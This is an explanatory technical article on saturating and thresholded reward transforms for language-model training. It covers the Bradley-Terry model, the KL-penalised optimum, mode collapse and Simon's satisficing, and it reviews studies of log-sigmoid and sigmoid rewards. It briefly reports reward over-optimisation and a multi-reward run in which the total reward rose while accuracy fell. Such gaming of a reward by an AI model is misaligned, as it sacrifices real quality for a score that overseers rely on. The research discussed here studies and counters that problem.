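# Saturating and thresholded rewards for language models on open-ended prompts

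## Reward scores, the training objective and the idea of a good-enough response

A saturating or thresholded reward is a training signal for a language model that stops rising, or nearly stops, once a response is good enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no such limit. Developers first collect human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better, then fit a *reward model* to those judgements. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, r. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. However high a response already scores, one that scores slightly higher gets more reward, and training shifts probability towards it.

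Training a policy toward the highest-scoring response suits a prompt with one best answer better than a request for a metaphor, a birthday present or a short story, where many responses would do and the policy doesn't need to settle on one. Several groups have transformed the score before training so that it flattens out near the top, using log-sigmoid or sigmoid curves, clipping, coarse grades, or a reward of 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. One hope is that the policy will keep its probability spread over many acceptable responses. Whether it does depends on where the scores come from and how training uses the differences between them.

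### Strict rankings of equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) uses the example of the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave these scores to five people who won titles that year: −1.3 for Novak Djokovic, −1.7 for Barbora Strýcová, −8.2 for Hsieh Su-wei, −15.4 for Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 for Robert Farah. Strýcová and Hsieh won their title together as doubles partners, but their scores differ by 6.5 points. Jack Sock, who won nothing there in 2019, scored −18.8, higher than Farah.

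Viswanathan and colleagues use *oversensitivity* to mean a reward model's tendency to give different scores to equally good responses. They counted scores within 3 points of each other as ties. By this measure, Skywork V1 correctly ranked 83.3% of the pairs that differed in quality, but it scored only 25% of the pairs of equal quality as ties.

One prompt proves little about reward models in general, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests the same problem with 102 prompts. One example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The benchmark checks whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The leading reward models in the paper's table scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100, so many of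 them handle the problem tolerably well. But a model can get a perfect mark and still strictly rank the seven colours, as long as their scores are close enough together. Even those small differences in score may be too large, because training can turn them into very large differences in probability.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂, for one prompt, at

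P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. On this reading, the Skywork scores absurdly imply that judges would prefer "Barbora Strýcová" to "Hsieh Su-wei" more than 99.8% of the time.

Developers fit the scores to pairs of responses, each with a winner and a loser, by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))). For a single pair, this loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, so one comparison cannot show that both responses were fine. Equal scores emerge only where judges split evenly across many comparable pairs. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that when judges do not split evenly over equally useful answers, the imbalance reflects personal context, differing interpretations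 or bias, and the reward model learns it too.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 50 points to every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write this as C(x), an arbitrary shift for each prompt x that the preference data cannot determine. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better, and the model provides no basis for a single cut-off across all prompts. Anyone who wants to flatten scores above "good enough" has to set that threshold separately for each prompt.

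### The objective and its optimum

Let π be the policy and π_ref the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Let u be the *transformed reward*, the quantity that training maximises. In ordinary RLHF u is simply r. For each prompt the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest value of

E[u(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

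E[u(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over these responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that were rare under π_ref. The KL weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over π, so they merge into −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β))]. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns those weights into a probability distribution:

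π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

Z is hard to compute, but it cancels when one compares two responses:

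π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((u(y₁) − u(y₂))/β).

Most of the theory of flattened rewards follows from this ratio. The free shift C(x) also cancels, so it doesn't matter that raw scores include it. Rewards affect the ratio only through their difference divided by β. At β = 0.05, the 0.4 points between Djokovic and Strýcová would multiply the odds in Djokovic's favour by about 3,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two responses that are equally probable under π_ref and differ by 0.1 in reward. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-scoring response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

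*Mode collapse* occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few responses even though many are acceptable. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, under common settings, a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the problem developers have posed, rather than the result of a defect in the optimiser. Their arithmetic is sound, but how much the effect matters in a given training run depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, since a reward gap of 0.1 may be trivial for one reward model and large for another.

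### Same ranking, different policy

If u is an increasing function of r, it ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as r does, so the best response is the same under both. But the trained policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which u can change.

A straight-line transform, u = ar + b with a positive, has the same effect as dividing β by a, because the constant b cancels in the ratio. A curved transform shrinks some gaps between scores more than others, and no choice of β undoes that.

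In an example from Wang and colleagues, a reference response marks the good-enough level for a prompt. Judges prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time, and response B 99.9% of the time. The gap between A and B in raw Bradley-Terry scores is about 2.3, so at β = 1 the optimum multiplies the odds of B against A by 10. Under the log-sigmoid transform, one of the flattening curves, the multiplier is 1.01. Lowering β to 0.05 raises each multiplier to the 20th power, which gives about 10²⁰ for the raw scores and about 1.2 for the flattened ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell A from B. If they are right, using the raw scores shifts the odds enormously toward B because of a difference that may be noise.

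A curved transform treats different parts of the scale differently, so the arbitrary shift C(x) no longer cancels and the result depends on where each prompt's scores fall on the scale. Each prompt therefore needs a reference response or some other zero point.

### How training moves the policy

The formula for π* describes the end point of perfect optimisation. Training moves towards it by *policy gradients*. At each step the training program samples responses from the current policy, scores them and subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the response's *advantage*. It then changes the network's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact gradient of the objective points the same way as the gradient that reduces KL(π, π*), so in principle each step moves the policy towards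 the optimum. In practice the program samples only a handful of responses per prompt and stops after a limited number of steps, and it does not directly reinforce a good response that it never samples.

The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward that the policy can expect, and it limits how far any one update can move the policy. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without that network: it draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also draws a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward m and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

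advantage of response i = (uᵢ − m)/s.

If a transform flattens rewards by shrinking every gap within a group by the same factor, the division in GRPO practically cancels its effect. For example, a group with rewards 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 gets practically the same advantages as a group with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Where the KL penalty is a separate term, as it usually is in GRPO, the division acts roughly like replacing β with βs for that prompt, so the pull towards π_ref is weaker when the rewards are closer together. PPO and RLOO in their basic forms have no such step, although many implementations add some rescaling of their own.

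### Simon's satisficer and the reward that imitates him

The idea of stopping at good enough is much older than language models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that the economic theory of his day required people to rank every possible outcome and then find the best one. He saw no evidence that anyone could do this in a choice of any complexity. Among other simplifications, he proposed a pay-off with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Simon had called such functions "flat" in an earlier draft (1953). The term *satisficing*, which means seeking an option that meets a set standard instead of the best option, dates from 1956.

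Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He acknowledges that a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory, and offers two replies. First, offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Second, if extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction, a step from 0 to 1 may approximate the seller's true utility well enough. The seller takes the first satisfactory offer. The standard for a satisfactory offer, which Simon calls the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

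A pass-or-fail reward works like Simon's two-valued pay-off, with the asking price replaced by a threshold score τ. Every response scoring τ or higher counts as acceptable and earns the same reward. Simon's second reply also applies here, since a smooth saturating curve is a utility function with diminishing returns. His reason for simplifying the pay-off applies less well, because he wanted to reduce the calculation required of a chooser with limited ability to calculate, whereas a reward model already produces a fine-grained score. The case for ignoring score differences above τ therefore has to rest on their unreliability or on the value of varied responses.

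Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward has no equivalent of the stopping rule that Simon's seller follows. A literal copy of the seller would draw responses from π_ref one after another and keep the first acceptable one. That procedure samples from the *filtered model*, the reference policy restricted to acceptable responses and rescaled to sum to one. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward, which for a reward of 1 or 0 is the probability of passing. Training keeps raising that probability, from 95% to 99% to 99.9%, as far as the KL penalty allows. A policy that always gives the same acceptable response gets as much reward as one that varies among a thousand acceptable ones, so the objective distinguishes them only through the KL penalty.

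So the trained policy is a maximiser with a coarser target. Simon might still have called it a satisficer. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes a later passage in which he allowed that a decision maker can satisfice either by finding the optimum of a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one. Maximising a flattened reward fits the first description, but it does not imply the spread of choices one might expect from a person who takes whatever comes along first.

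### Over-optimisation and the measurement of variety

*Reward over-optimisation* means that the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as judged independently, stalls or falls. Nathan Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, reproduces a 2022 example in which researchers split their preference data in two, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Over-optimisation is a different problem from mode collapse, which is a loss of diversity. A policy could repeat one excellent poem, or write many different bad poems that the reward model scores highly. Evidence that a flattened reward reduces over-optimisation is therefore not evidence about its effect on diversity.

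Diversity can be measured in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same set of responses. *Entropy* is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible response or category of response. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Its exponential is an effective number of options, which is eight for eight equally common answers. A cruder measure is the number of distinct answers in a sample, which grows with the size of the sample.

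Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) offer a good test case in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 750 responses to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, but the effective number of comparisons was only 6.23. Even 6.23 overstates the variety, because 132 responses offered several metaphors at once. Among responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

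Other measures work on the text without any labels. *Distinct n-grams* counts the different runs of n consecutive words in a set of responses, usually with a correction for length. *Embedding distance* uses a network to turn each response into a vector, and reports one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. It comes closer to measuring differences in meaning, but two responses to the same prompt can have different ideas and still score as similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8, a level that earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is therefore safer than drawing a conclusion from one similarity figure.

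### Does preference training lower diversity?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) gave an early systematic answer in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by PPO with a KL penalty. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The PPO model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's, as measured by distinct n-grams and embedding distance. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, and they suggest this may be because the measures suit short texts.

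Kirk and colleagues also raised the KL weight β, which should hold the policy closer to the more varied supervised model, but diversity for a given input fell further. This is not what the formula for π* would lead one to expect, because π* approaches π_ref as β grows. The optimum is therefore not a reliable guide to how a training run will behave.

In more recent work, much of the diversity loss occurred before reinforcement learning began. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the diversity of the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks after each stage of training. On average, the "Think" models lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity during supervised fine-tuning. They lost another 4% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and regained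 4% during reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" models lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

Word-level counts would have missed much of this loss of diversity. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But an AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss came with some benefit.

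The reinforcement learning in these models used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the small effect at that stage is weak evidence about training on a learned score. The figures for supervised fine-tuning matter more here because, by the ratio formula, responses with equal transformed reward keep the relative odds they had under π_ref. If fine-tuning has already narrowed π_ref, as in the Think line, a reward that treats all acceptable responses alike would leave the distribution over those responses just as narrow at the optimum.

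## The log-sigmoid transform and its reference response

Every increasing curve preserves the ranking of responses, so the ranking cannot determine which curve to use. Wang and colleagues chose one by first asking what distribution of responses training should produce. Their answer leads to a single formula, the *log-sigmoid-centred transform*, which compares each response's score with that of a reference response to the same prompt. They published it in 2024 with encouraging results on small models, but later results are less favourable.

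### Deriving the transform

Suppose that a judge calls each response either good or not good, and let p(y) be the probability that the judge calls response y good. Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to match the distribution of the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y),

where ∝ means "proportional to". A response that is certain to count as good keeps its full weight and a response with an even chance keeps half, before a final rescaling makes the weights sum to one. Developers may want a stronger push towards good responses than this, so Wang and colleagues add an exponent:

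target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β).

When β = 1, the exponent is 1 and has no effect. When β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and p(y)^10 is the probability that ten independent judges would all call the response good.

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β). It coincides with the target if exp(u(y)/β) equals p(y)^(1/β), and taking logarithms of both sides gives

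u(y) = log p(y).

The next step is to get p(y) from a reward model. If the model was trained on single responses labelled good or bad, its score is the log-odds of "good", so p(y) is σ(r(y)). But most reward models are trained on pairs, which leaves the shift C(x) in each prompt's scores arbitrary. If the shift is +50, log σ(r) is practically 0 for every response to the prompt, so training can't tell the responses apart. If it is −50, log σ(r) practically equals r, and the transform has no effect. The log-sigmoid of a pairwise score is therefore not meaningful unless the score is centred first.

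Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "good" as a comparison. A response is good if the judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If the reference response has score r_ref, the Bradley-Terry formula gives p(y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), and so

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The shift adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels.

Under this definition, a response that scores the same as the reference has a 0.5 probability of being good, and a clearly worse one still has a small probability. Responses below the reference therefore keep some of their weight, so even at β = 1 the target is not the filtered model.

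### The shape of the curve

The formula gives these values:

| Score minus reference score | Probability of beating the reference | Transformed reward u | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| +5 | 99.3% | −0.007 | 0.007 |

The slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that the judge would prefer the reference. So an extra point of raw score adds almost a full point of reward for a response that nearly always loses to the reference, half a point for one level with it, and almost nothing for one that nearly always wins. Responses that score above the reference all get rewards between −0.69 and 0. The reward has no lower bound, and a response 20 points below the reference gets about −20.

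At β = 1, the raw score weights each response in proportion to its odds of beating the reference, which have no upper limit. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so the second gets about 10 times the weight of the first. The transformed score uses the probability instead, which cannot exceed 1, so the weights are 0.99 and 0.999 and the second is only about 1.01 times the first.

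At the bottom of the scale, the two rewards behave almost identically. A response that beats the reference 0.1% of the time and one that beats it 1% of the time differ by a factor of about 10 under either reward. The transform therefore still separates bad responses from very bad ones and compresses only the differences near the top.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found some support for Wang and colleagues' doubt that a reward model can tell a 99% response from a 99.9% one. They converted their reward model's scores into probabilities of beating a reference response and compared these with verdicts from DeepSeek-V3, a language model used as a judge. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, and less well above it.

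### Choosing the reference response

The reference has to represent a good response, but one that the policy can realistically reach and that falls in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. For helpfulness, a refusal would be far too low a standard, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scored them, and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores.

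They estimated that percentile instead of computing it directly from the 64 scores. They assumed that each prompt's scores follow a normal distribution and trained two small predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation. The 85th percentile is then the mean plus about 1.04 standard deviations. So the reference "response" in the helpfulness experiments is only an estimated score, not an actual text.

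Setting the reference too low or too high defeats the purpose of the transform. If two responses have raw scores 2 points apart and the reference lies 3 points below the worse one, the gap between their transformed rewards is only 0.04, so training does little to improve on either, even if both are poor. If the reference instead lies 5 points above the better one, the gap is 1.99, almost the same as the raw gap.

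The percentile rule is weak on prompts with many acceptable answers because it sets the standard relative to what the reference policy already produces. Even if nearly all of the policy's answers to an easy question are correct, about 85% of them still fall below the reference score, where the curve is steepest. For example, Skywork V1 scores two correct answers, the Wimbledon winners Hsieh Su-wei and Juan Sebastián Cabal, 7.2 points apart. If the reference score were −1.5, the transform would leave that gap almost unchanged. The log-sigmoid flattens differences among acceptable responses only when the reference score is near the bottom of their range, and a fixed percentile cannot ensure that.

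One alternative replaces the single reference response with a sample. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew 100 responses per prompt from the reference policy and rewarded each new response with the fraction of them that it outscored. When they plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts, the relationship departed from a straight line on most of them, and by different amounts, which suggested why a per-prompt correction is necessary. Because ranks ignore the size of score gaps, applying a log-sigmoid to the scores first would not change the rewards.

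A rank-based reward also limits the differences among top responses. Any two responses above the 85th percentile differ by at most 0.15, although two equally good responses in the middle of the distribution can differ by more. Balashankar and colleagues got a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than several existing methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a similar one on summarisation. They did not compare against the log-sigmoid, so their results don't show which kind of reference is better.

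The number of reference responses seems to matter less than having at least one. Fu and colleagues varied the number from one to ten for a sigmoid reward and got similar training curves, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

### Why the sum of two transformed rewards acts like "and"

Developers often want responses that are good in two ways, such as helpful and harmless, but a plain sum of raw scores lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on the other. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their summed raw scores are equal, so training on the sum does not favour the balanced response. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that a response is good in both ways is the product of the two probabilities, and the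 logarithm turns this product into a sum. Adding the two log-sigmoid rewards therefore rewards being good on both qualities, and at β = 1 it favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 (0.81 to 0.45). *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent example of the problem with plain sums. In a mathematics run that added rewards for correctness, format and length, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The argument for adding log-sigmoid rewards depends on the independence assumption, because the two separate scores contain no information about how the judgements might interact.

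### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each example contains a conversation with a digital assistant, two candidate replies to its last turn, and a human judgement of which reply is more helpful or more harmless. The helpfulness set has 44,000 examples and the harmlessness set has 42,000. They used half of the training data to train the reward models and the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, which has 220 million parameters and is tiny by today's standards. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a very small model in Google's PaLM 2 family. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data to produce the reference policy. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several KL weights, with the raw score and with the transformed score.

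The transformed reward needed smaller KL weights to move the policy equally far from π_ref. For helpfulness, the published settings correspond to β between about 0.02 and 0.14 with the transform, and between about 0.09 and 0.29 without it. Wang and colleagues explain that once the reward has saturated, the policy gains nothing by moving further away. They therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence, which is fairer than comparing them at equal β, where the raw-score policy would have moved further.

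Two evaluators that took no part in the training judged the results:

- T5-XXL, a larger reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same preference data. A helpfulness response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the reference policy's responses, and a harmlessness response won if it scored above the 95th.
- A medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which they prompted to choose between a response from the trained policy and one from the reference policy. They showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

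The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score on both tasks, according to both evaluators and at every level of KL divergence. Wang and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without giving figures, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The first evaluator's pass mark for helpfulness, the 85th percentile, is also the level at which the transform starts to flatten the reward, which could favour a method designed to lift responses above that level. But they report consistent results for other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 evaluator used no percentile.

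They also compared the spread of scores under policies with roughly matched KL divergence. The transformed reward led to fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. The drop in low scores fits the shape of the curve, which is steepest for poor responses. The drop in very high scores may also be an improvement, because the highest scores from T5-base often did not match those from the larger T5-XXL model. The transform reduced this mismatch most for high-scoring responses, which is evidence of less over-optimisation.

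An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transform separately. Centring alone, which only subtracts r_ref, performed no differently from the raw score, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the optimum. The log-sigmoid without centring, which sets r_ref to 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score. The log-sigmoid therefore helped only when combined with a reference specific to each prompt.

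In the last set of experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts only from the helpfulness data. They counted a response as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the reference policy's median on both qualities. They compared the sum of transformed rewards with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weightings for the raw scores and reporting the best. The sum of transformed rewards did better at every level of KL divergence. For these runs they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, and they say their choices are probably not optimal.

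Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with *best-of-k sampling*, which requires no training. It draws k responses from the reference policy, here up to 191, and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. The transform preserves the ranking under a single reward, so best-of-k would pick the same response, but it changes the combined ranking when there are two rewards. The transformed sum again did better. They attribute this gain, and the gain for PPO policies still close to π_ref, mainly to the "and" effect. The advantage grew for PPO policies far from π_ref, which they attribute to reduced over-optimisation.

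### Stock phrases, but no measure of diversity

Wang and colleagues designed the transform to reduce over-optimisation and to combine rewards, and they do not claim that it prevents mode collapse. Neither the paper nor its appendices measure the diversity of responses to a single prompt, whether by entropy, counts of distinct answers or n-grams, or embedding distance.

The closest result to a measure of diversity is a count of stock patterns. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues counted responses formatted as lists, which earlier work had found to be a habit of policies trained on raw scores. For harmlessness, they noticed that policies began to give similar answers to different questions as the KL divergence grew. They ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, on responses from a raw-score policy with a KL divergence of about 14. The dominant topic was advice to talk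 to a professional. They then counted the responses from each policy that contained any of seven words, including "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police". The policies trained on transformed rewards produced substantially fewer lists and fewer referrals to professionals.

This is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about diversity. The seven words came from the habits of a policy trained on raw scores, so the count would miss any new stock phrase that the transformed reward encouraged. The count also measures sameness across prompts, whereas mode collapse is about repeated responses to one prompt. A policy could do very well on this count while giving the same well-tailored answer every time it received a particular question.

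### Later tests

Fu and colleagues ran the main later test of the log-sigmoid in a comparison of methods to counter over-optimisation. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter Google model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They set the reference at the 85th percentile, as Wang and colleagues had done, but used a KL weight of only 0.005. With the raw score, the reward kept rising while DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's responses less and less often, and the log-sigmoid did not prevent this.

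The log-sigmoid transform did prevent a collapse. After one pass through the data, Fu and colleagues compared each policy with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, using a length-adjusted win rate. The policy trained on the raw score had a win rate of 0.1% and the log-sigmoid policy 47.6%, slightly below the 50% that would mean no change. Without the length adjustment, the log-sigmoid policy's win rate was 53.8%, but its responses had grown by about 70%. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of 10, the log-sigmoid policy scored 4.8, against 4.6 before reinforcement learning and 1.9 for the raw-score policy. A plain sigmoid of the centred score did best on both benchmarks, with a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

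These results conflict with the 2024 results less than they seem to. Both studies found the log-sigmoid far better than the raw score where over-optimisation was severe. Fu and colleagues also compared the methods at only one KL weight, about a quarter of the smallest weight Wang and colleagues used with the transform for helpfulness. In a separate test on the raw score, Fu and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, so a stronger penalty might have helped the log-sigmoid too.

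Fu and colleagues favour a different explanation for the failures, that PPO's value function learns badly from very large rewards. The log-sigmoid can have that problem because it has no lower bound. Their comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, because their sigmoid also used a different reference, averaging over ten sampled responses instead of taking the 85th percentile. They tracked reward scores, win rates and benchmark scores, none of which measures diversity.

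*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tested the two parts of a different curve separately, using the same Anthropic data and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Its curve for harmlessness is a steep straight line below a threshold and a logarithm above it. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line, which removes the flattening, slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness. Removing the extra steepness below the threshold did much more damage, mainly to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues never tested the two halves of the log-sigmoid separately, but if the same holds there, much of its benefit may come from the pressure it keeps on poor responses, and little from flattening the reward for good ones.

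## Sigmoid and two-piece reward curves

The log-sigmoid flattens the reward for good responses but keeps it almost as steep as the raw score for poor ones. Later, Fu and colleagues used a plain sigmoid, which flattens the reward for poor responses too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead used a utility curve from economics, which is steeper than the raw score for poor responses and bends only gently for good ones.

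### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues call their method *Preference As Reward* (PAR). For each prompt, the training program samples M reference responses from the reference policy and scores them. A new response y then earns

u(y) = (1/M) × Σ σ(r(y) − r_ref,m),

where r_ref,m is the score of the m-th reference response and the sum runs over all M of them. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer y to that reference response. The reward is therefore the modelled probability that y would beat one of the M responses picked at random. Fu and colleagues use ten by default.

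The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of the same probability. With a single reference response, the two curves compare as follows:

| Score minus reference score | Sigmoid: reward | Sigmoid: slope | Log-sigmoid: reward | Log-sigmoid: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | −1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.313 | 0.269 |
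| +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's slope equals the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by the probability of beating the reference. For very good responses that probability is close to 1, so the two curves flatten in almost the same way. Four points below the reference, the log-sigmoid is about 55 times as steep as the sigmoid. If a response improves from 6 points below the reference to 4 points below, its reward rises by 1.98 under the log-sigmoid but by only 0.016 under the sigmoid.

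The sigmoid's flat bottom matters most when every sampled response to a prompt is poor. If the sample also contains a decent response, the sigmoid still separates it clearly from the bad ones, and training can reinforce it. If all the responses lie far below the reference, their rewards are nearly equal and provide little training signal. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on training video generators, reports a similar failure with rewards from a network that judged whether a video looked real. The network's raw outputs were often so large, positive or negative, that the sigmoid pushed them close to 0 or 1. The differences within each group of samples almost vanished and training stalled. The remedy was to use the raw outputs and clip the advantages. But that sigmoid had no reference response to centre it, so the failure may reflect poor centring as much as the flat bottom.

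### Why a bounded reward, and why steep at the start?

One of Fu and colleagues' two design principles is that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make the value function's target more variable and harder to learn. The value function's bad predictions then produce extreme advantages, which lead to overly aggressive policy updates.

They support this with a theorem that caps the variance of the total reward at 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount applied to later rewards. They trained with d = 1, where the cap is infinite. The intuition still holds, because a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, although the KL penalty adds some variance to the total.

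The other principle is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its responses initially score about as well as the reference responses, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the scores rise, the slope falls and each further gain has less influence on training.

According to a second theorem, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. This can only be true under some further condition, because σ(x − 10) belongs to the same family and is almost zero for most responses early in training, which makes its gradients and their variance far smaller. The policy would also learn almost nothing from it, so low variance alone is a poor reason to choose a curve.

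The experiments support the second principle better. Several other S-shaped curves, including tanh and steeper sigmoids, performed about as well as PAR when centred on the reference, and worse without centring. Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(x − 3)), which is nearly flat around the reference and steepest 3 points above it. Its win rate was lower early in training, and over-optimisation appeared later. The position of the steep part seems to matter more than the exact formula.

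### A typical response is not a good-enough response

PAR puts the steep part of its sigmoid at the level of a typical response from the reference policy. If two responses come independently from π_ref, each is equally likely to be the better one, so the reference policy's average reward is 0.5. Putting the steep part there helps early learning, but its position doesn't depend on whether a typical response is already acceptable.

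On the Wimbledon question, Skywork V1 gave the five correct answers scores from −1.3 for Novak Djokovic to −19.3 for Robert Farah. If the reference policy produces all five equally often and the reference set contains one sample of each, Djokovic earns a PAR reward of 0.82 and Farah earns 0.10, even though both answers are correct. At β = 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by more than a million.

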